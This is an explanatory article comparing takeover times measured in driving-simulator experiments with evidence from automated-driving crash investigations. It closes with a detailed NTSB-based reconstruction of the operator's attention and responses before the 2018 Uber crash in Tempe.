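# Driver takeover times in experiments compared with evidence from automated-driving crashes

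## What is measured when a driver takes over from automation?

A takeover happens when the person in the driver's seat resumes control of a car that has been steering itself and regulating its own speed. Research on takeovers has grown quickly since about 2010, much of it in driving simulators. In experiments, people usually resume control within a few seconds of a signal to do so. Over much the same period, US investigators have examined fatal crashes in which the person in the driver's seat acted in the last instant before impact or not at all. The two sets of findings are hard to compare because experiments and crash investigations mostly concern different kinds of automation and measure time from different moments.

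### What the driver has to do

The usual terms for driving automation come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a technical standard from the engineers' association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). Levels 2 and 3 matter most here.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road at all times. In a one-page chart published with its standard, SAE International (2021) instructs drivers to "constantly supervise" these features and to steer, brake or accelerate as needed. Some Level 2 cars let the driver take both hands off the wheel, as Ford's BlueCruise does on certain mapped highways, but the driver must still watch the road. This is because a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events, according to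 the SAE definition quoted in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2026). A Level 2 car may sound a warning when its sensors pick out a hazard, but it cannot warn of one it has not detected, so the driver must notice and respond to that hazard without help.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving within set limits (certain roads, speeds or weather). The driver may look away, even to watch a video, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), a Level 3 handover is not immediate, so an inattentive driver has some time to get ready. SAE calls this person a "fallback-ready user". Under the SAE table that the law firm Simmons Wavelength reproduces in *Level of Driving Automation*, the user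 must be receptive to a request and respond "in a timely manner". A major aim of takeover experiments is to establish how many seconds count as timely.

A test vehicle with a safety operator is harder to classify. Its system is meant to do all the driving eventually, but until the system is reliable, a person sits behind the wheel to catch its mistakes. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as running a "developmental automated driving system". In later testimony, NTSB faulted the operator for failing to monitor both the road and the system, which is the duty of a Level 2 driver. She also could not count on a takeover request, because Uber had not designed the system to alert its operator, as KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported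 from NTSB's preliminary findings.

All of these describe what the designers expect. SAE International gives the example of someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control holds the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. That person still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". So a car's being at Level 2 is no evidence that its driver was watching. A driver who is not monitoring the road is disengaged, regardless of where their hands or eyes are.

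### The steps of a response

Suppose a car has stopped in the lane ahead on a fast road at night. When it becomes visible depends on the lighting, the curve and crest of the road, and any traffic in between. A driver who is looking elsewhere then has to look back at the road. At Level 3, the takeover request is meant to prompt this. At Level 2, the driver looks up by choice or because the car detects the averted gaze and sounds an alert.

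Next the driver has to recognise the hazard, which means seeing the car ahead and realising that it is standing still. NTSB describes the main visual cue as looming, the growth of an object's image on the retina as the distance closes. Expectation also matters, because a driver on an almost empty interstate late in the evening is not ready for stopped cars in the way a driver in rush-hour traffic is. The driver then chooses how to respond, normally by braking or steering into another lane, and moves their hands or feet. The car begins to slow or turn only after that movement.

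A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which NTSB cites, is evidence that the duration of these steps can depend on what the driver was doing beforehand, so they can't be added up as fixed delays. The participants were driving manually and looking down at an in-car task. A hazard appeared after they had looked up, with roughly 2.5 seconds left to avoid a collision. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often. All the drivers were already looking at the road when the hazard appeared, so the longer glances had slowed a later step.

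The steps can also overlap or occur in a different order. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers, focusing mainly on Level 3 automation. It distinguishes physical readiness, such as having the hands back on the wheel, from the start of conscious control. Studies it cites found that the time to physical readiness varies little across traffic situations, perhaps because it is closer to a reflex. A driver can therefore be holding the wheel before understanding why a takeover is needed.

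Cameras can track a driver's eyes, and sensors in the steering and pedals can register the hands and feet, but experimenters and investigators have to infer recognition and choice from the steps before and after. A gaze record is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems. In an NTSB test, a Ford's camera system classified a man as looking through the windshield while he stared at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel.

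### Two clocks

Experimenters know exactly when the takeover request sounded, but they differ on when takeover time ends. The international standard ISO 21959 measures it from the start of the request to the start of manual driving, and Liang and colleagues found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some end takeover time when the driver is physically ready to steer or brake. Others, including Liang and colleagues, end it at the first conscious input, which studies generally detect when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved past 10 percent of its travel. Two laboratories could therefore report different takeover times for the same driver. The second reading is more useful, with takeover time ending when the driver first deliberately steers, brakes or switches off the automation. A 2-degree turn is small, however, and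 does not guarantee that the car avoided a collision.

Crash investigators often have no takeover request to start from, so they count backwards from the impact, the one moment that is nearly always certain. The table below compares the two ways of measuring time in an invented case with round figures. A car travels at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) towards a stopped car that comes into view 300 metres ahead. Hard braking would slow it by 7.5 metres per second every second. At that rate it needs 60 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2 seconds without braking.

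| Investigator's clock: seconds before impact | Experimenter's clock: seconds after the request | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3 | The stopped car comes into view |
| 7 | 0 | The automation issues a takeover request |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | The driver first brakes or steers |
| 2 | 5 | Last moment at which braking would stop the car short |
| 0 | 7 | Impact, if the driver has done nothing |

The takeover time in this example is 2.5 seconds. The time budget, which is the time the experimenter or the system allows between the request and the collision (or other limit the automation has reached), is 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues call the difference the takeover buffer, here 4.5 seconds, and regard a negative buffer as hazardous. A positive buffer can still overstate how much time the driver has to spare. In this example, a driver who means to stop cannot use the last 2 seconds of the buffer, which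 leaves 2.5 seconds.

Time available is the investigator's counterpart to the time budget. It runs from the moment the hazard could first be seen to the last moment when braking or steering would have avoided it. In the table, that is 8 seconds, from 10 seconds before the car reaches the hazard to 2 seconds before. Time available does not depend on a takeover request. It is shorter than the seconds of clear view, which are easier for investigators to calculate (the distance of clear view divided by the car's speed, or 10 seconds here) but include the final period when it is too late to brake or steer clear. The length of that period depends on speed and on whether the next lane is empty, because a driver at highway speed can often still swerve around a hazard when it is too late to brake.

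Time to collision is the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed or direction. For a stationary obstacle, it is the distance divided by the car's own speed, and it matches the left-hand column until the driver responds. For a moving obstacle, it is the distance divided by the difference in speed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 300 metres behind one travelling at 20, therefore has a time to collision of 30 seconds, compared with 10 seconds if the obstacle were stationary. The figure is accurate only if it is calculated for the right obstacle. In one of the Ford crashes, the car's log recorded a time to collision of 7.3 seconds when the impact was 2.0 seconds away, probably because the sensors were still following another car that had swerved out of the lane.

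If the automation reaches a limit and gives no warning (a silent failure), takeover time can't be measured from the warning. In an experiment, the researcher can start timing at the critical event instead, such as the moment the car stops steering, because the researcher decides when it occurs. On a real road there may be no such moment. According to the NTSB, Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow for a detected stationary vehicle at speeds above 65 mph, for fear of false alarms and sudden needless braking. A car that holds its speed towards a stopped vehicle under that rule is working as designed in a situation the design left to the driver, so there is no moment of failure from which to start timing.

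If a driver never brakes or steers (a non-response), takeover time cannot be measured because it has no end point. Investigators usually still report the time the driver had available.

### NTSB, NHTSA and their evidence

Two US federal bodies produce most of the crash evidence. NTSB investigates individual crashes, determines a probable cause and issues safety recommendations, but cannot enforce them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the rules for vehicles and oversees manufacturers' duty to sell cars free of safety defects. In 2017, after its first investigation of a fatal crash under partial automation, NTSB recommended that new cars record the state of their automation in a form investigators could use. NHTSA never required this, and in 2026 NTSB closed the recommendation as "Unacceptable Action" and replaced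 it with a new one.

NHTSA's evidence covers many crashes in little detail. Since July 2021 it has required manufacturers to report any crash in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was involved, an airbag deployed or a vehicle needed a tow. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 such incidents, about 85 percent of the total, and Ford 35. These counts are a poor guide to which cars crash more, because the two companies learn of crashes differently. NTSB found that 83 percent of Tesla's reports began with data transmitted by the car, whereas Ford's transmission programmes did not include airbag deployment, and Ford learned of one fatal crash from a post on an owners' forum.

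NTSB's evidence covers few crashes in great detail, and the most dependable part usually comes from the airbag control module. This unit contains the event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and throttle position from just before a crash. Nearly all new US cars have one. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gives the existing federal minimum as 5 seconds of data, sampled twice a second. At that rate an investigator can time the first touch of the brake only to within half a second, which is imprecise when takeovers typically last a few seconds. In the invented case above, a 5-second record would also miss the first half of the approach. NHTSA will require 20 seconds at ten samples a second, but manufacturers need not begin phasing that in until September 2028, and most have until 2031 to comply fully. The new rule will not require a record of whether the automation was on.

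Crash investigators use automation logs, which manufacturers keep voluntarily and in their own formats. The best logs include what the sensors detected, which warnings the car requested and a few images from the forward camera. Logs can also be incomplete or missing. Of the two Ford units that NTSB removed after crashes in 2024, one had stored 2 seconds of data from before the impact and the other had stored nothing about the crash. Without Ford's help, NTSB could not have read the units or established that BlueCruise was engaged. Data sent to the manufacturer over a mobile network can cover a longer period before a crash, but in one of the two cases the only continuous stream stopped five and a half minutes before the impact.

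Evidence about the driver's attention comes from a driver monitoring system, usually a camera, which estimates whether the driver is looking at the road. The Ford units stored 5 seconds of gaze direction and a single photograph from 2 seconds before impact. Other cars have only hands-on detection, which infers from torque or touch on the steering wheel that the driver is holding it, but does not measure where the driver is looking. Phone company records list the times of calls and texts but do not cover games or social media apps, so a blank record does not rule out phone use. Sometimes investigators cannot get the records at all. NTSB sent several subpoena requests for data on one driver's second phone number and had received nothing by the time it published.

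Investigators have to estimate separately what the driver could have seen. They calculate the sight distance from the road's curve and gradient, the lighting and the likely position of other traffic, then convert it into seconds using the car's recorded speed. The position of other traffic is often the least certain input. If a car ahead hid the hazard until it changed lanes, the driver may have had much less time than the road alone would allow, and the evidence for when that car changed lanes may be one person's memory. A witness in one of the Ford investigations estimated that 5 to 15 seconds passed between her own swerve and the crash behind her.

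## How quickly do drivers take over in experiments?

Most takeover experiments use a driving simulator, where the researcher decides where the other cars are, when an obstacle comes into view and when the takeover request sounds, so nobody has to estimate sight lines afterwards. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over. The averages from single experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Two well-known experiments, one with a crash in the road and one with no hazard, show that much of that range comes from how researchers set up the takeover.

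### A crash in the lane ahead

Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), tested 32 BMW employees in a BMW simulator with a full car body on a moving platform. In a practice drive, participants drove by hand, switched the automation on and off, and learned what the takeover request looked and sounded like. In the test drive, the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h (75 mph), overtaking slower cars. The researchers told participants that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road completely until a request came, which corresponds to SAE Level 3.

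The researchers gave participants a visually demanding task to keep their eyes off the road. Half did it on a handheld tablet and half on a display in the centre console. The task ran for 30 seconds at a time, with one-minute breaks, and participants saw a graph of their score to keep them absorbed.

After about 14 minutes on average, while the participant was busy with the task, a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the instrument panel. At the same moment, the car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash in the right-hand lane. The middle lane was free, so the participant could either brake or steer around the crash. Half the participants had a time budget of 5 seconds and half had 7. The researchers measured takeover time up to the first deliberate input, using steering and braking thresholds that many others later adopted. They excluded four people who had been paying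 extra attention to the road, which left 28.

When participants had 5 seconds to take over, they first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. With 7 seconds, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65. Those with 7 seconds started to respond at least one second later on average, and they checked their mirrors more often before changing lanes.

The faster responses were also rougher. Gold and colleagues had 13 other employees drive the same route manually, with no warning. Peak acceleration from braking or swerving averaged 6.81 metres per second squared in the 5-second automated group, compared with 2.89 among manual drivers who had the same time. With 7 seconds, the figures were 5.67 and 1.78. Three people in the 5-second automated group stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder, and in both automated groups only a minority looked over their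 shoulder before changing lanes. If another car had been in the blind spot, some of those quick takeovers could have ended in a collision. The manual group was small (five drivers with 5 seconds, eight with 7), so its averages are imprecise, but the difference in acceleration is large.

### No hazard at all

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is wrong, as when a car is about to leave the motorway at a planned exit. Their 26 participants, aged 20 to 52 according to Claims Journal (2017), rode at 70 mph along a simulated motorway in ordinary traffic. They either watched the automation or read a newspaper, and the car prompted them to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017), describes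 the prompt as an icon on the instrument panel with a computer-generated voice that said "please resume control".

Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. In a later paper, *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues estimated that removing the time pressure lengthened the median takeover time by 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on how occupied the driver was. Drivers may have taken longer because they had no reason to hurry, and some may have finished what they were doing first. Surprise is a less likely explanation because the takeover requests came so often.

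The same paper also reviews 25 earlier studies, which show a similar pattern. The most common time budgets were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, with average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. Eriksson and Stanton concluded that emergencies had dominated the research. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reported their warning against using data from emergencies to decide how much notice a driver needs for a routine handover. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) said designers should plan for the whole range of times, not only the average.

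### Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis

Besides urgency, the two experiments differ in the task, the number of requests and the kind of people who took part, so comparing them directly cannot show how much each difference matters. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these influences by pooling 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies dated from 2000 to 2018, and 116 of them came out in 2015 or later.

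Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, and only five studies used a real car. Of the 520 averages, 458 come from experiments at Level 3 or above and 62 from Level 2. The researchers excluded studies that required a hand on the wheel during automated driving, so the Level 2 results cover only hands-free driving. Only 34 averages come from takeovers with no request, so the overall mean is a poor guide to how quickly drivers respond when the automation fails without warning.

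The extremes of the range come from unusual tasks. In a 2016 experiment, participants only had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and they took an average of 0.87 seconds. In a 2018 experiment, the takeover request was a 60-second countdown, and participants took an average of 19.8 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways:

- **Within-study comparison.** They took pairs of conditions from the same experiment that differed in one respect, such as with and without a warning tone, and averaged the difference in seconds. Because everything else stayed the same, the difference can be read as an effect. The drawback is that each comparison rests on only 4 to 17 studies.
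- **Between-study correlation.** They coded every experiment for 18 features, including participants' average age and the type of request, and checked which features went with long or short takeover times across all 520 averages. This uses far more data, but features that tend to occur together are hard to tell apart.
- **A linear mixed-effects model.** This estimates the effects of several features at once. It also gives each study its own baseline, since one laboratory's participants may be slower than another's for reasons that nobody recorded.

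The model predicts the natural logarithm of the average takeover time, T. Leaving out the terms for missing data, it is:

ln T = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3 or above) − 0.213 (audible request) − 0.180 (vibrating request) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (device in hand) − 0.466 (high urgency) − 0.219 (medium urgency) + 0.182 (other road users to consider)

Each bracket equals 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. High urgency means a time budget of 8 seconds or less, or an instruction to react as fast as possible. For a Level 3 car that issues an audible request to someone doing a hands-free visual task, with high urgency and no other traffic to worry about, the terms add up to 0.766, and e raised to that power gives 2.15 seconds. Because the model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, each feature multiplies the time by a fixed factor. Holding a device multiplies it by about 1.26, which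 raises the time in this example from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds.

The table gives the change in average takeover time, in seconds, under each method. The model's figures are changes around that 2.15-second case.

| Feature | Within-study comparison | Between-study averages | Mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low urgency or a long time budget, instead of high urgency or a short one | +1.35 | +1.70 | +1.28 |
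| Device in the hand | +1.33 | +1.07 | +0.56 |
| Visual task | +0.29 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Audible request | −1.41 | +0.47 | −0.51 |
| Other traffic | +0.49 | +0.26 | +0.43 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 | not coded | not coded |

Urgency has a large effect whichever method is used. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction the psychologist Heikki Summala drew in 2000, for braking in ordinary driving, between how fast people can respond and how fast they are motivated to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts their seating position before taking over. The distinction would also help explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Older people have slower reactions, but if takeover times depend mostly on motivation, a cautious older driver may take over sooner than a relaxed younger one.

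Holding a device delays takeover much more than looking at one. In a separate experiment, Zhang and co-workers found that moving the arms from a task to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the request. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between the tablet and the centre console in 2013, but they could easily have missed one with only 28 participants, so the pooled result is more reliable. Listening tasks and mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect in the model.

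An audible request is the only feature in the table that is linked to shorter takeover times by some methods and longer ones by others. Within single experiments, drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster with a sound than with a purely visual request, although that figure comes from at most five studies. Across all studies, average takeover times were longer with a sound, probably because researchers who used one were more often simulating Level 3, where takeovers were slower for other reasons. In the model, which accounts for the level of automation, a sound again shortens the takeover. Vibration had a similar effect to sound, and any request saved 0.58 seconds compared with none.

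The overall average of 2.72 seconds is probably too short for a driver who has never had to take over before. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. Drivers were also about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request. The average leaves out participants who never responded.

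Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times vary more in groups with longer average times. Across 397 conditions, the average takeover time and its standard deviation (a measure of how far individual times scatter around the average) had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Gold's data show the same pattern on a small scale. When the time budget rose from 5 to 7 seconds, the standard deviation rose from 0.34 to 0.66 seconds for braking times and from 0.66 to 1.33 seconds for steering times. A change that slows the average driver by a second therefore tends to slow the slowest drivers by more than a second, so adding the same safety margin to every average will leave some of them with too little time.

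In their meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues gave a study of 20 people the same weight as a study of over 100, and did not grade the studies for quality. Their model also left much of the variation unexplained, with more than three times as much unexplained variance between studies as within them. Driving speed, fatigue and the loudness of the takeover request are possible causes, but the researchers did not code them. They advised against using their results to estimate the likelihood of crashes or to set a standard time budget.

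### What later reviews confirm and change

The final version of Liang and colleagues' review of 100 articles, published in June 2026, repeats the 2019 average of 2.72 seconds. They did not calculate a new average because they judged that re-estimating effects from earlier meta-analyses would add little. They mainly conclude from this figure that no single takeover time suits every situation. They list 28 conditions from three experiments published between 2016 and 2019, with averages from 1.88 to 4.33 seconds. In the 2016 experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, while a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Both results fit the 2019 findings on traffic and listening tasks. The effect of age remains unsettled, since older drivers were slower than younger ones in one of the three experiments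 (4.33 seconds against 3.61) and no slower in another.

They also compared the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, which researchers had compiled in 2019. The average takeover in those cars took 1.14 seconds, less than half the simulator figure. This difference is a reason not to apply simulator times directly to the road. But the comparison does not control for urgency, task or driver, so it does not show that simulators slow people down.

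The larger change since 2019 is in how researchers think the time budget should be set. Earlier reviewers looked for a single number. In 2015, two of them concluded that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and in 2017 others suggested that 10 seconds seemed adequate. Liang and colleagues argue against any fixed number and want the car to predict how long a particular driver will need in a particular situation, then add a buffer. They describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The evidence for this curve is qualitative, and in their 2025 preprint they still called their account of it a hypothesis that needed to be tested and quantified.

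Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis have published a newer meta-analysis of 51 studies of Level 2 and 3 automation, which NRSO, a road-safety site at the National Technical University of Athens, summarises. As in the 2019 results, takeover times were shorter when there was a request and longer when the time budget was larger, but the sizes of the effects are very different. Their meta-analysis associates a request with a 64.7 percent shorter takeover, whereas the 0.58-second difference in Zhang's data is about a fifth of an average takeover time. Sekadakis and Yannis put the effect of the time budget at 1.8 percent per extra second. In Gold's experiment, two extra seconds made the first braking input about 50 percent later. An extra second may matter more when the time budget is short.

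Two other findings are in the opposite direction. Heavier traffic was associated with shorter takeover times, perhaps because drivers were more alert, and urgent requests were associated with takeover times that were 36.7 percent longer. The disagreement over urgency may be partly one of definition, since Zhang and colleagues coded the urgency of the situation (mainly the seconds to a collision), while "urgent" here describes the request. The disagreement over traffic is harder to explain. Some of the evidence that traffic slows takeovers comes from experiments that changed only the traffic, and these experiments deserve more weight than a comparison across studies with different roads and tasks.

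Sekadakis and Yannis also found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and swerving, more weaving within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. Gold and colleagues had seen the rough manoeuvres in 2013, but only in one simulator with one scenario, while Sekadakis and Yannis drew on a broader set of studies. This doesn't show that responding quickly causes crashes, because drivers respond fastest when they have the least time, which is also when a crash is most likely.

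### From the first response to steady steering

Takeover time ends at the first deliberate input, but a driver may need much longer to return to normal driving. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured this recovery in *Transition to manual*, a simulator study at the University of Leeds. Participants travelled along a three-lane motorway at 70 mph, and the automation switched off for a minute at a time, leaving them to drive. In one drive it switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds. No obstacle appeared at these handovers. The researchers divided the first minute of manual driving into 5-second slices and tracked steering, lane position and gaze in each.

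For about 10 seconds after the handover, drivers made few steering corrections. Corrections then increased sharply, and at about the same time the car's position in the lane became more variable. Both stabilized only 35 to 40 seconds after the handover. Merat and colleagues interpreted the first 10 seconds as a delay before drivers had properly resumed control, and they suggested about 40 seconds as a comfortable transition time, almost six times the longer of Gold's two time budgets.

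When the automation switched off on schedule, drivers looked at the road more steadily and made more of the small corrections that keep a car in its lane than when it switched off because they had looked away. After those unscheduled handovers, their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. These drivers were both inattentive and unable to predict the handover, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

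These figures are uncertain. The paper reports results for 37 people, but 46 completed the study and the researchers say they dropped 12, which would leave 34. Everyone had taken part in two earlier studies of automation in the same simulator, so people new to it might take longer to settle. The participants had little reason to steer hard in the first few seconds because there was no hazard ahead, and an emergency would probably have shortened the delay.

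Some reviewers have nonetheless counted that delay as a takeover time. Eriksson's table of earlier studies lists Merat's result as a takeover time of 10 to 15 seconds, alongside Gold's 2.06 to 3.65 seconds. This would explain the 15-second maximum in Eriksson and Stanton's review. However, Merat and colleagues measured how long drivers took to regain control of the steering, not how soon they first touched it.

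## What did the operator do before the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe?

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself north along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down until about a second before the impact. The NTSB could time the last seconds almost as precisely as an experimenter, because the car logged what its sensors detected, a tablet on the dashboard logged what the operator touched, and a camera filmed her.

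The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. On mapped routes the system did all the driving, including turns and traffic lights. The operator had to monitor it with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal so that she could take over quickly.

### The last ten seconds

The table combines the car's log with NTSB's analysis of the video. The times at which the operator looked down and up are approximate.

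| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Speeds up from 35 mph as the speed limit rises | |
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres (350 feet) ahead; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object; the system assumes it is stationary | Still looking down |
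| 4.2 | "Vehicle", stationary | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | "Vehicle", travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", stationary | Still looking down |
| 2.5 | "Bicycle", travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
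| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system starts suppressing its brakes | Still looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds as the system plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Steers left, which switches off the automation |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after impact | Travelling at 37 mph | Brakes |

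The system tracked Herzberg for 4.4 seconds before it calculated that a collision was imminent. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the delay came from how the software predicted movement. It combined an object's past positions with a typical goal for that type of object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and started again, so it never determined that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they would stay where they were. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although operators told NTSB that they encountered people doing so. The car slowed from almost 45 mph to 39 mph before the impact, mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

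If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster build-up of braking than Uber allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms could make the car brake violently without need. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If braking within these limits could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

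The system did not alert the operator when the suppression began. The alert came only when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg. Contrary to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the system did have alerts for other events, such as reaching the edge of the mapped area or a sensor failure.

Vasquez's takeover time depends on which event it is measured from. She steered 5.58 seconds after the car first detected Herzberg, 1.18 seconds after the system calculated that a collision was imminent, and 0.18 seconds after the alert. The shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis was 0.69 seconds, so she steered too soon for the alert to have been the cause and was almost certainly responding to what she saw.

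The operator took about one second to respond after she looked up. Drivers in Gold's experiment took longer, first braking after 2.06 seconds when they had a 5-second time budget, but their times included looking up from a task. The one-second estimate is rough because NTSB says only that she looked up "about 1 second" before impact. Sperling (2018), in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*, reported that Tempe police put the interval at half a second. By either estimate, most of the delay came before she looked at the road.

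### The rest of the trip

The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. The automation had been on continuously for the last 19 minutes. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode since her training.

Shortly before those 19 minutes began, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging. She took control 3 seconds later, noted the event on the tablet, and switched the automation back on 10 seconds after taking over. Her response time to this takeover request was close to the 2.72-second average from experiments, but on the same trip she missed a hazard that came with no useful warning. This is a single case, and NTSB does not report where she was looking when the alert sounded.

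The NTSB analysed where the operator looked during the 39-minute drive. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 percent of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the first lap, about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of Mill Avenue. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car covers a third of a mile in 26.5 seconds.

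In roughly the last 3 minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, or about once every 8 seconds. Seven of these glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. Her final glance down lasted about 5 seconds, which was not unusual for this trip. It began slightly before the radar first detected Herzberg, so the operator had no clear chance to notice Herzberg before looking away.

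Records from a video-streaming service show that Vasquez's account was playing *The Voice*, a television singing contest, continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the entire time she was on public roads. In-car video shows her taking a phone out of a backpack about 15 minutes before setting off and placing it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view.

### What she said she was looking at

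Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been attending to the tablet, which operators used to record unusual events. She said her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat.

The tablet's log is strong evidence against part of this account. After she switched the automation back on, 19 minutes and 12 seconds before the crash, she did not touch the tablet, and it displayed nothing that needed her input. The log could not record glances, so it does not rule out that she looked at the tablet's route map. But the video showed her looking lower than the tablet, towards where she had put the phone.

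The operator's lawyers later gave a different explanation. They said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee, while the television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Both locations differ from those she originally gave. The streaming records establish only that the show was playing, so they cannot settle on their own whether she was watching it. NTSB concluded that she was distracted by her personal phone.

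Which screen the operator was looking at matters little for understanding how she responded. If her lawyers' account is right, the distraction was work-related, which affects how much blame she deserves, but she would still have been disengaged for most of the time the pedestrian was in view.

NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that usually works. In a separate statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attributed it to her 73 earlier runs. That is plausible, but the glance analysis covers only the final trip, so it can't show whether her attention had declined over those runs. She also put the phone in the console before the car left the garage, so whatever part complacency played, she did not simply start the drive attentive and gradually lose concentration.

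### One operator and few other safeguards

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber combined the jobs. A new tablet made recording easier, and with one person per car the company could run more cars. Vasquez, who had started her training in the passenger seat, switched to the single-operator role on 25 October. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, were using two people.

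NTSB found that going from two operators to one removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and their presence would also have reminded the operator of her duties. The tablet was simpler than the laptop, but the person responsible for watching the road occasionally had to look away to use it.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's driving system was on. The companies' stated reasons were that the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

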